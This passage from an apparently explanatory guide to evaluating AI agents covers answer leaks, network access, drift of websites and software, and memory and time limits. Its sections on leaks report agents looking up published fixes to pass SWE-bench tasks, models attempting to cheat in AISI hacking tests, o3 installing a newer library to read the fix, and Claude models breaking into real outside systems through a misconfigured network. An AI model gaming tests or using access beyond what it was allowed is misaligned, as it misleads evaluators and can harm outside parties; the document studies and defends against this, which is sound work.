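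| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 | 10 → 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 | 15 → 8 |

Composer 2.5 and GPT-5.4 were nearly tied in the open environment, but GPT-5.4 led by 3.6 points in the strict one. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at its highest effort setting and between 3.8 and 5.2 at its three lowest.

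Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells a competing model, Composer, and prefers its own benchmark, CursorBench, which uses repositories that are not public. However, Composer had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain says Cursor does not treat the model's original score there as reliable.

Two details of the set-up limit how far the numbers apply to other tests. Cursor's SWE-bench images predated the official repair, so newer images should leak less through the version history. The repair doesn't stop agents from finding answers on the web, which was by far the more common source in the audit. Agents also tried to retrieve answers more often when Cursor's prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

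### Why a leak changes rankings

A leak can change how models rank as well as inflate their scores, because the number of points a model gains depends on how often it looks for the answer and on how many tasks it would otherwise have failed.

Let *p* be the share of tasks an agent can solve unaided and *q* the share for which it retrieves the answer. If a retrieved answer always passes, and the agent retrieves answers for easy and hard tasks equally often, its expected score is

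*p* + *q*(1 − *p*)

When agents can look up answers, an evaluation can rank a weaker agent above a better one even if the evaluator treats both alike. For example, an agent that can solve 60% of the tasks and looks up half the answers scores 80%. An agent that can solve 70% but looks up only a tenth of the answers scores 73%.

Cursor's results for Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro fit this formula quite well. With *p* at 73.0% and a score of 87.1%, *q* is 52%, and retrieved answers should make up 60% of the successes. In the audit, they made up 63%. The same calculation gives a *q* of 45% for Composer 2.5. Composer may therefore have looked up slightly fewer answers than Opus but gained more from them, because it could solve fewer tasks unaided.

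Models differ in how readily they take shortcuts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, with 475 episodes for each. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of episodes, whether or not the attempt succeeded. AISI reviews trajectories by hand for all its published capability results and knows of no case in which cheating inflated them.

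The problem has probably grown as models have improved. In the logs that CAISI examined in 2025, GPT-5 solved three Cybench tasks with answers from the internet, o3 solved one, and the other models solved none this way. Cursor's audit of Opus 4.8 Max found that most of its successes involved retrieved fixes. The benchmarks and prompts were different, so these figures don't establish a trend, but an evaluator can't assume that an environment good enough for last year's models is good enough for current ones.

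### Auditing instead of closing the leak

Reading the trajectories afterwards is the main way to discover leaks that nobody thought of. Cursor hid the outcome from its auditing agent, presumably so that a pass or fail wouldn't influence its judgement. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, by contrast, reports that CAISI gave its reviewing models the outcome because they had trouble telling whether an episode had succeeded. It also gave them the intended solution, which made them much less likely to flag legitimate work. CAISI starts with criteria that flag too much, has people check the flagged cases, and combines the verdicts of several reviewing models.

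An audit is less useful for correcting a score. CAISI suggests discarding the affected episodes when there are few of them and automatically counting them as failures when there are many. If the audited trajectories were typical, the second rule would lower Opus 4.8 Max's score on SWE-bench Pro from 87.1% to about 32%, well below the 73.0% it scored in the strict environment. Opus could evidently have solved many of the tasks whose fixes it looked up, but the audit doesn't show which ones. Discarding the episodes avoids this penalty but leaves each model with a different set of tasks. When retrieval is common, it is better to block access to the fixes and run the test again.

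Counting such episodes as failures makes more sense when the prompt forbids looking up answers and the evaluator wants to enforce the rule. CAISI found that some of its rules had been missing or too broad. In one hacking benchmark, it had told agents not to look up any details about a software vulnerability beyond those provided, though it considered downloading the program's source code a normal part of the work. The new rule allows the download but forbids published analyses and attack code. An unenforced rule puts the models that obey it at a disadvantage, because other models can score higher by breaking it.

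### What closing the network costs

Agents also use the internet for legitimate purposes. In CAISI's tests, they mostly used it to install software packages. On hacking tasks, they also read documentation and, for some cryptography puzzles, used a public database of factorised numbers. Blocking the network prevents these uses as well as keeping agents from looking up the answers.

The drops in score that Cursor measured may therefore be partly due to losing useful help from the web, such as documentation. Opus 4.6's score barely fell, which suggests that this help made little difference on these benchmarks, but newer models might make better use of documentation. Cursor did not test the effect of losing this help separately from the effect of losing the published fixes. A test that removed only the fixes and left the rest of the web open would separate the two, but it would be hard to build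 because copies of the fixes exist in so many places.

Evaluators have chosen different settings depending on what they want to measure:

- *No network.* CAISI now runs its coding tests completely offline. The evaluator has to install every package a task might need beforehand, or agents will fail for lack of a tool.
- *A list of permitted sites.* For hacking tests, CAISI allows package installation and certain named sites. Cursor's proxy works in a similar way for coding.
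- *A list of blocked sites.* Scale AI, a company that also runs evaluations, blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, and saw performance fall by about 15%, according to CAISI. This catches only the sources the evaluator knows about.
- *An open network.* AISI has deliberately given agents internet access in a hacking test, to match what a capable human attacker would have.

Even a short list of permitted sites can give an agent access to the solution. In CAISI's logs, o3 used a package manager to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, and then read the corrected code. A proxy like Cursor's could allow the same thing, because its list includes package registries. Jain calls Cursor's proxy a best-effort control. An evaluator can prevent this kind of access by offering only package versions from before the fix, or by installing everything in advance and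 running the agent offline.

Developers normally have web access, and finding that a newer version already fixes a bug saves them time. If the claim is about how well an agent maintains software with everything a developer has at hand, the web belongs in the test. But every task in SWE-bench has a published fix, while most bugs that developers meet at work do not yet have one. For a claim about repairing unsolved bugs, a closed network is therefore closer to real work in the respect that matters most. New tasks from private repositories would let evaluators test this ability with the web open, since the fixes would not be online.

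Scores from tests with and without internet access are not comparable. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access when it learned from others' published trajectories, rather than from the benchmark's documentation, that they were running it without.

### Access through setup errors

Sometimes an agent has access that no evaluator chose to give it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. According to Anthropic's first report in July, neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had known of the error.

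In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. A router error had given them a better starting position than AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

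### A check before the first run

Both errors were about what the agent's machine could reach, which an evaluator can test directly. The test should run from inside the environment after a normal reset, with the same user account and permissions as the agent.

1. **Files.** Take a few distinctive lines from the reference solution, or the secret string in a hacking task, and search for them in everything the agent can read. This includes configuration files, caches, logs, installed packages and, on a website, old orders and messages. Look for the grader and its hidden tests as well.
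2. **History.** List every commit in the repository, including any that no branch leads to, and confirm that none is later than the task's starting point. Search the older commits for the solution too, in case an earlier episode saved its work under an old date.
3. **Accounts.** Write down what each login, key and saved password permits. Then try something that should fail, such as opening the shop's administration panel as the test customer.
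4. **Network.** Try to reach an ordinary public website, the site that hosts the original code, the site that hosts the benchmark, and a package registry. Only the permitted ones should answer. If the environment has several machines, try the protected ones directly from the agent's starting point.

A search for exact text will miss a solution that is worded differently, and the evaluator will not think of every route to an answer. It therefore also helps to give the most capable agent available a few of the tasks and tell it to find the answers by any means inside the test system except solving the problems. The agent should work in a copy of the environment whose outside connections the evaluator has already tested. The evaluator adds anything the agent finds to the list of repairs, and repeats the check whenever the image, the network settings or the models under test change.

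## Keeping the task the same when websites, software and models change

An environment that passes all these checks in March may be a different test in September, even if the evaluation team has not changed it. Shops change their prices, websites add robot checks, developers release new versions of software packages, and companies update the models they offer. This change in the content of a test that keeps the same name is called *drift*.

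Suppose the phone-case task used a real online shop, and the agent had to order a blue case for less than $15. The evaluator tests model A in March, when the shop sells one for $14. By the time model B comes out in September, the case costs $16 and no agent can complete the task. A reset can't undo this, because the shop's owner changed the price.

### How websites change

Some tasks in OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, use real websites. XLANG Lab, which maintains the benchmark, describes problems with these tasks over 15 months in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). One task needed a file export that speedtest.net later removed. The car-rental site Budget.com introduced CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs. NBA.com blocked visitors from some regions, and tasks that involved future dates or reservations became impossible as time passed.

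Sometimes a website redesign breaks only the grader. Epoch AI describes an OSWorld task to find the cheapest hotel in New York on TripAdvisor. Its grader looks for certain elements at exact positions in the page's code, so after a redesign even an agent that finds the right hotel would fail.

Two evaluators can also see different pages on the same day. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues point out that a website's content and default language may depend on the visitor's country. Robot checks may depend on the internet address, so if model A runs from an office and model B from a cloud data centre, the address becomes a confound. A pop-up advertisement can also interrupt one agent's episode and not another's.

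A benchmark that runs on live websites can lose many of its tasks. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 live websites, but *SynWeaver* (Wang, Hao and Yang, 2026), a study of training methods for browser agents, kept only 388 of them. It dropped Google Flights and Booking because their tasks no longer worked, and Cambridge Dictionary, Coursera and Google Search because of strict robot checks. It also dropped Google Maps because the agents had trained on a map site in WebArena and the researchers wanted to test them on unfamiliar sites.

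The six sites had 255 tasks, about 43 each, so the five unworkable sites account for roughly 210 tasks, a third of the benchmark. A score on the 388 tasks outside these six sites is not comparable with a score on all 643, because sites differ greatly in difficulty. The study's best agent completed 2% of tasks on Allrecipes and 40% on BBC News.

### Choosing how much of the web to freeze

An evaluator can accept drift and test all agents at about the same time, or replace the live web with something that changes less.

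| Option | What stays the same | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Live sites, all agents tested close together | Roughly the same pages for every agent | Repeating the test later, undoing purchases |
| Cached pages | The content of every saved page | Pages that nobody saved, tasks that change data |
| Self-hosted sites | The site's software and data | Variety, and the time to run the servers |
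| Deterministic copies of real sites | Data, dates and page design | Robot checks, logins and unplanned changes |
| Automatically recreated sites | The copy's code and, with care, its data | Some accuracy in the copy and its graders |
| Generated worlds | All the pages and the search results | Resemblance to any particular real site |

An evaluator comparing two agents on live sites should run both on each task within a short time of each other, from the same internet address and with the same language settings, and alternate which goes first. The comparison is then fair for that day, but adding a third agent months later requires testing the first two again.

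Evaluators can save copies of web pages, as Mind2Web 2 does, and work from those afterwards. This suits tasks that only involve reading. If the agent itself browses the saved copies, it may follow a link to a page that nobody saved, which penalises agents that take an unusual route.

Self-hosted sites such as WebArena's can process orders and posts, and they change only when the evaluator updates them. But their clocks usually keep running, so if a task asks for last month's orders and the database ends in 2023, the correct answer changes as time passes.

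In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues keep conditions the same by fixing the dates, time zones, prices, stock and messages on their copies of well-known websites. They also removed CAPTCHAs. Evaluators can switch on slow responses or error messages through the web address, so every agent faces the same ones. The developers host the sites, which saves evaluators work but makes them depend on the developers for any updates.

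Building such copies by hand is slow. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes VeriEnv, a system in which a coding agent rebuilt 149 sites from screenshots. Each site took an average of 83.5 minutes and $3.60, including debugging and writing the tasks. Four graduate students checked a sample and found that about 90% of the functions worked, although the figure for search was only 81%, and that agents could carry out 90% of the tasks as described. The automatic graders gave the right verdict in 76% of cases. VeriEnv was built for training, where some wrong grades may be tolerable. In an evaluation, an error rate of 24% could easily hide the difference between two models.

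### What a random seed fixes

The most common cause of those wrong verdicts was a lost random seed. A seed is a number that a program uses to generate its random choices, so the same program with the same seed makes the same choices every time. The phone-case shop might sell a blue case for $14 under one seed and $18 under another. When a recreated site was reset without preserving its seed, its data changed, but the grader still used the old answer. Rerunning the program that works out the answer revealed and corrected these errors.

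In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) used seeds to generate four collections of websites. These contain 15,476 articles on 77 invented sites, about people and events that don't exist. Their search tool always returns the same results for the same query, so they could change one thing while holding the other results constant, which they couldn't have done on the live web. When they put a single false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%.

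The seed does not fix the agent's behaviour, so Shah and Ozgur ran every question ten times in each condition. The seed also does not guarantee the same articles, because it covers only the world's outline, and GPT-5, which wrote them, may produce different text next time. OpenAI could also change or withdraw the model. Shah and Ozgur say that anyone with the same configuration can recreate the same worlds, but it is safer to save the finished pages and the search index, and to keep the seed as a record of how they were made.

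### Whether results hold on another version of a site

Results on a frozen site may depend on which version was frozen. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from the early web to the present. The goals and data were the same in every version, so differences in score between versions came from the design or from chance.

These are the success rates of two small open models that worked from screenshots with numbered marks on the page elements:

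| Version | Qwen-3 VL 8B | Gemma-3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 10.3% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 21.0% | 14.5% |

Gemma scored higher on the first three versions and Qwen on the last three. An evaluator who tested only version 2 would have reported Gemma as the clear winner, while one who tested only version 4 would have reported Qwen. The human baseline was 97.1% on every version, so the older designs did not make the tasks impossible.

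When the same models read the page's HTML instead, Qwen scored between 20.4% and 27.8% and was ahead of Gemma on all six versions. The way the scaffold presents the page therefore affects how well a result from one version holds for the others.

Training on a single version can make agents perform worse on others. Without extra training, Qwen-3 4B scored 22.0% on version 1 and 18.8% on version 5. After training on version 1 alone, it scored 23.0% and 9.7% respectively. Testing only on version 1 would have shown a small improvement and missed the drop on version 5. Training on the first five versions raised the model's score on the unseen sixth version from 23.0% to 29.7%.

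The models in these tests were small and failed most of the tasks. Stronger agents may cope better with unfamiliar designs, but a test on one version can't show whether they do.

### What frozen sites leave out

Critics argue that frozen sites leave out much of what makes the web difficult. Real pages load slowly and show unexpected notices, and items sell out while the customer is paying. An agent that handles such problems badly could do well on a frozen copy and still perform poorly for its users. Garg and colleagues themselves write that synthetic sites often lack the complexity of real ones, so agents can become too closely adapted to them.

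The usual reply is that frozen sites are suited to comparing models with everything else equal, while live tests show whether an agent works on the web as it is today. Shah and Ozgur describe their synthetic worlds as a complement to tests on the real web, not a replacement.

An evaluator can compare agents on frozen copies of websites, then give them similar goals on the live sites, limited to harmless steps. If model A leads on the copies and model B leads on the live sites, the trajectories may show the reason, such as A stopping at every cookie notice.

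Designers can also add irregularities to a frozen site, as REAL does with delays and errors. One version of the shop in *TIMEWARP* has pop-up advertisements, which caused some agents to fail. But designers can add only the difficulties they think of, so live tests are still needed to find the others.

### Software packages

Software changes too, even inside a container. Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks, such as compiling an old program. Version 2.0 came with fixed container images, so every episode started with the same files. But the agents had internet access, and some tasks depended on packages, data or web pages outside the image. According to the release notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026), nine tasks had outside dependencies that had changed. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later counted twelve in *Benchmarks as Software*.

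The simplest fix is to put everything the task needs into the image. If that isn't possible, the evaluator can pin the dependency by requesting one exact version instead of the newest. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues note that pinned packages no longer receive bug fixes and security updates. This is usually acceptable for a benchmark in a closed environment, as long as the evaluator applies updates to all agents at once and then reruns them.

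To detect drift, an evaluator can rerun each task's reference solution before each evaluation. Buchanan and colleagues found this more dependable than asking models to find it, because the cheaper models they tried often disagreed about which tasks had drifted. If a reference solution fails, something has changed, but the task may still be possible. An agent can look for a replacement when a download disappears, for example, which a fixed script can't do. On one drifted task, agents succeeded 75% of the time before the repair, and the maintainers had to fix only the reference solution.

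The check also misses drift when a new package version makes the task easier and the reference solution still passes.

### Models that change behind the same name

According to Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues, companies may also update a model they serve over the internet without changing its version name. The evaluator then compares two different models while believing they are the same one.

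In the early years of web agents, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 23.5% on WebArena in one study and 31.4% in a later one. With 812 tasks, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of nearly eight points. The later study used a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the model), which may have been better at using websites. But WebArena's tasks were public, so the model may also have been trained on material about the benchmark. The two scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Newly written tasks on the same websites would have helped, because general skill should carry over to new tasks but memorised answers should not.

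Evaluators can reduce this risk by requesting a dated model version where the provider offers one, and by testing the models they compare in the same period. AgentLab stores the date, benchmark version, package versions and operating system with each study. It can also add the results to a public journal, where later users can see whether the same agent's score has changed.

An open model whose weights the evaluator has downloaded is a useful reference for detecting changes in the environment. Its weights don't change, so if it scores 40% in March and 30% in September with the same scaffold and settings, and the difference is larger than the noise, the environment has probably changed. Adding ten points to every model's September score may not correct for this, because the same change can affect models differently. In *TIMEWARP*, the same redesign affected two models very differently.

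### What repairs did to Terminal-Bench scores

Buchanan and colleagues audited all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and found defects in 28, some of which had more than one. In 16 tasks, the tests did not match the instructions, for example by enforcing a requirement that the instructions never mentioned. Twelve tasks had drifted, and eight had overly tight limits on memory, time or processors. The developers had reviewed the benchmark extensively before its release, using human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts to cheat.

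The team then tested 19 agents on version 2.0 and on the repaired version 2.1. Scores rose by up to 12 points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold gained the most and climbed three places in the ranking. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on version 2.1, perhaps because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard and they would have failed them anyway.

Little of this rise came from repairing drift. Five tasks account for about 63% of all the change on the repaired tasks. Their pass rates rose from at most 15% to more than 50%, and one rose from 5% to 80%. None of the five had drifted. Their old tests had mostly been rejecting valid solutions since release.

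On the eight tasks whose only defect was drift, the average pass rate fell by about five points after the repair. The largest fall was on a task where a broken software build had left the grader with nothing to compare the agent's output against, so the grader had accepted wrong answers. Drift can therefore raise scores as well as lower them. Several of the other changes in pass rate were small enough to be noise.

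The order of the agents changed much less than their scores. The rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Without ties, the formula for *n* agents is

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

where *d* is the number of places an agent moved. For 19 agents, a correlation of 0.958 means that the squared moves add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved between one and two places. The confidence interval, which the team calculated by resampling the tasks, runs from 0.881 to 0.979. At its lower end, a typical move would be nearly three places. Some of these moves would probably have happened in any rerun, with or without repairs.

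Scores on versions 2.0 and 2.1 can't be compared, even by adding a fixed number of points, because some agents gained twelve points and others lost a few. Rankings are more stable than scores. An agent that was far ahead on the old version is very likely still ahead on the new one, but a lead of one or two places may depend on the version.

Repairs can introduce new confounds. An earlier set of fixes by the Chinese company Z.ai added a note to five tasks telling the agent that it could not read images directly. The note suited one set-up, but it would make the work harder for an agent that can read images, which would have to obey it. Version 2.1 left such notes out so that every agent gets the same task.

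### Repairs under an unchanged name

OSWorld had similar problems on a larger scale. Its developers spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before releasing it in April 2024. In 2025, about ten people worked for two months on about 300 reported problems. They moved some tasks to websites with weaker bot checks, extended booking periods from four months to eight or more, and marked tasks that were likely to change again. They also changed many graders to accept several correct results.

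The result, OSWorld-Verified, replaced the old tasks in place. XLANG Lab asked users to compare scores on the new tasks only with each other. But according to Epoch AI, recent publications still call the benchmark just OSWorld, so readers often can't tell which set of tasks a score is based on.

XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the graders and left the task descriptions alone where it could. In its review, Epoch AI found that the update had affected most of the instructions and that another 10% had changed since. It also found that about 10% of the tasks depended on live internet data and about 10% had serious errors.

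These later changes make progress harder to interpret. The best score rose from 60.76% in July 2025, as reported by XLANG Lab, to almost 70% by the time of Epoch AI's review. The changed instructions could explain that whole rise, but only if nearly every change had turned a failure into a success. By August 2026 the best score had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results. The changed instructions are too few to explain a rise of that size on their own.

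Version numbers would solve part of the problem if they meant the same thing everywhere. OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, is a separate and harder benchmark with 108 long tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a revision of version 3.0 with 19 tasks repaired and 8 removed. Since that release, Terminal-Bench has used three-part numbers that tell evaluators what to do with their old results:

- *First number:* the tasks, instructions, tools or resources have changed, so the evaluator has to run the agents again.
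- *Second number:* only the grading has changed, so the evaluator can grade the old episodes again.
- *Third number:* the change should not affect scores, so the old results remain valid.

The second rule works only if the evaluator has kept what the grader needs from each old episode. The third category includes pinning a dependency that used to change. Old results then stay comparable only if the dependency had not already changed in a way that affected the agents.

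## Fixing the machine, the time limit and other incidental details

The test machine can make a task easier or harder even if the task's content stays the same. Agents do much of their work on this machine, such as installing packages, compiling programs and running test suites. If the machine is too small or the time limit too short, an agent can fail a task that it would complete with more resources or time. Smaller details, such as the operating system and the name of the user account, can influence what the agent tries.

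### Guaranteed memory and the memory limit

An evaluation harness often runs many containers that share one machine's memory. Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing containers, has two settings for this. According to Kubernetes' *Assign Memory Resources to Containers and Pods*, the *request* is the amount of memory a container is guaranteed, and the *limit* is the most it may use. A container can use more than its request if the machine has memory free, but the system kills it if it exceeds the limit.

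Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory, and the evaluator uses that figure as both the request and the limit. An agent works for ten minutes using 0.3 GB, then runs a test suite that needs 2.1 GB for one second. The system kills the container and the episode fails, even if the agent had already solved the problem. With a request of 2 GB and a limit of 6 GB, the same agent would probably have finished.

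Brief spikes like this are normal for coding agents. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code's memory use in 144 episodes without memory limits. The scaffold used about 185 MB. Test suites and package installations raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, usually for only a second or two. In the most extreme episode, memory use peaked at 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. Repeating the same tests could raise memory use further, because some programs did not release their memory between attempts. A limit that was high enough for the first attempt might therefore be too low for a later one.

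Harbor, the evaluation harness for recent versions of Terminal-Bench, lets each task declare its processors and memory. According to Harbor's *Managing Resources*, how strictly these values are enforced depends on a policy for each provider of test machines. Two evaluators can therefore use the same task files and still give their agents different amounts of memory.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic ran into this problem when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of its episodes failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Its machines guaranteed each container the specified resources and killed it as soon as it used more, while the leaderboard's provider let containers briefly exceed the specified amount.

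To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap at all, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. It published the results in February 2026 in Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. These are the three settings for which it gives failure rates:

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure failures | Success compared with the strict setting |
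|---|---|---|
| As specified, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

The main effect of extra resources, up to three times the specification, was to prevent crashes. Successes rose by less than crashes fell because, as Anthropic observed, most of the agents that crashed had not been on the way to a correct solution.

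Beyond that point, the crash rate fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every episode saved from a crash had succeeded, more than half of this gain must have come from episodes that had previously ended normally with a wrong result. The extra memory had made the tasks easier by letting agents install large packages and run heavy test suites.

A similar test on SWE-bench showed a smaller effect. Anthropic varied the memory on 227 problems, with ten episodes per problem, and scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. A smaller effect is roughly what one would expect, because these tasks need less memory.

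### Why limits favour some models

A memory limit can change how models rank because they approach the same task differently. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs very little memory. With a generous limit, both approaches can work.

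Anthropic found the same direction of effect in several Claude models, though the size varied, and it did not test other companies' models rigorously. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, give results for 13 models from four companies. They ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them. Every model scored higher without limits, by 5.6 points on average, but the gains were uneven:

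| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.3 came first under the memory and time limits, and Opus 4.6 came first without them. Each score has a margin of error of about four points either way, so that change could be due to chance. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 were almost level under the limits but eight points apart without them. That change is harder to explain by chance, although the largest contrast among 13 models tends to look bigger than it is. The team removed both limits together, so the results don't show which mattered more.

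### Calibrating the limits

Anthropic recommends specifying two amounts for each task, one that the container is guaranteed and a higher one at which the system kills it. The evaluator can find the second by experiment:

1. Run the benchmark with the limit equal to the guaranteed amount, then with two, three and five times that amount, and then with no limit. Keep the model, scaffold and tasks the same.
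2. At each setting, record the infrastructure failures and the success rate separately.
3. Look for the range in which failures fall clearly but the success rate does not change significantly.
4. Set the limit within that range, and publish both amounts together with the way the machine enforces them.

For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this gives a limit of three times the specification, which removed about two-thirds of the infrastructure failures without significantly changing the score. Other benchmarks will need different multiples.

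The third step is weak because whether a change is significant depends on how many episodes the evaluator runs, so almost any limit will pass in a small experiment. With five runs of 89 tasks at each setting and a success rate of around 60%, a difference of up to six points would not be significant if the episodes are treated as independent. It is safer to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say two points, and to run enough episodes to rule out anything larger. The evaluator should also calibrate with several models, including one that tends to install large packages.

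Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, chose its processor, memory and time settings by first running the tasks with ample headroom, then finding values that did not affect the scores. It reports fewer errors and timeouts than version 3.0. The remaining errors are mostly refusals by the model and answers that exceed its maximum length.

Anthropic looked for a limit that gave about the same score as strict enforcement, while Terminal-Bench looked for one that gave about the same score as ample resources. In Anthropic's data, those two scores are almost four points apart. A tight limit rewards economical agents, which is reasonable to test because memory costs money. For a general comparison of models, though, limits that agents rarely reach are better, because differences in how providers enforce them then hardly matter and other evaluators are more likely to get the same score.

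The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which covers two coding models, reports that each agent benchmark was run four times because infrastructure problems caused large swings between single runs. Averaging over several runs reduces these swings but not the bias from a memory limit that is too low, so calibration is still necessary.

Some benchmarks measure the speed of the agent's program, and then the processor affects the grade directly. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up existing programs, names the exact processor as well as the limits: four or eight cores, 4 to 32 GiB of memory and eight hours. If the agent uses up the memory, the episode still counts. (How to count failed episodes is a separate decision, which comes with grading.)

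### Time limits

In September 2025, OpenBlock Labs submitted results that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, at the top of the Terminal-Bench leaderboard. The company had given the agent 30 minutes for every task, although the limit for most tasks was five. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), this lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two unchanged. The maintainers believed that the company had acted in good faith, but they withdrew the score. OB-1 came first again in a second test with the correct limits, which showed that the extra time had not decided its rank.

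The choice of time limit can decide which model wins. In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) set agents 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft, with limits of 4 to 18 hours. They also tested six models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter of the full time, and Fable led by 10 points with the full time. Astra worked up to every limit, while Fable stopped by itself after 82% to 88% of the time allowed.

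A time limit can affect an agent that knows about it, even if the agent never reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had four hours in some episodes and eight in others. On the aircraft task, it scored 14.3 points higher with eight hours, even though 38 of the 48 eight-hour episodes finished within four. The extra time can't plausibly explain the whole difference, because the other ten episodes would each have had to gain almost 70 points from it. Under the shorter limit, Opus often stopped after about an hour. GLM-5.3, by contrast, worked for the same length of time and scored the same on this task whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen.

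Evaluators therefore have to fix both the actual time limit and the information about it in the agent's prompt. Since version 3.0, Terminal-Bench has included the time limit in its instructions to agents. An evaluator who lengthens the limit but leaves the old figure in the prompt may see little change in how a model like Opus performs, and could wrongly conclude that time doesn't matter.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task the same limit of eight hours. Frontier models rarely or never reach it, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Even a generous limit can therefore restrict one model but not others, so it is worth reporting how often each model ran out of time.

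When an evaluation is partly about speed, the evaluator can report results at several time limits. *TML-Bench* (2026), a test of data-science agents, treats 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds as separate conditions, because producing a quick first solution and improving it step by step are different abilities. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends plotting success against the deadline and publishing the curve with the hardware and limits.

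A method that needs less computing is to rescore finished episodes as if the limit had been shorter. *AlphaDiana* (2026) did this at 17 shorter limits for agents answering reasoning questions, and counted correct answers as failures if they arrived too late. In 35 of 36 combinations of model, system and benchmark, at least one shorter limit kept 99% or more of the original accuracy. This can save a great deal of computing time. But the rescored results are valid only if the agents would have worked in the same way under the shorter limit, and Opus's behaviour in *OWE-Bench* shows that they may not. If the prompt mentions the limit, the evaluator should confirm the new one with fresh episodes.

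### Load and time of day

Most time limits are set in real time, which includes the time an agent spends waiting for its model provider to respond. An agent with a five-minute limit can take 30 steps if each takes ten seconds, but only 20 if the provider is busy and each takes fifteen.

Anthropic has noticed anecdotally that pass rates change with the time of day. It suspects that variations in the provider's response time are the cause, but has not measured the effect. As a precaution, the evaluator can easily alternate the models within each session, spread the episodes over several days and times, and record how long each call to the model took. If the slow calls cluster in one model's failures, the time limit is probably too short.

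Comparisons of speed are more sensitive to test conditions. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which times agents that operate a computer, warns that its results depend on the providers' speed at the time of testing. It measures the time spent carrying out actions separately from the total, so an evaluator can at least tell a slow test machine from a slow model.

Some measures do not depend on the clock at all. For a button or link that soon disappears, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* counts the opportunities the agent had to act. If there were *R* opportunities and the agent acted correctly on number *r*, its margin is

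(*R* − *r* + 1) / *R*

An agent that clicks a link at the second of five opportunities has a margin of 0.8, and one that misses it has a margin of zero. This measure works when the benchmark sets the link's time limit in steps instead of seconds.

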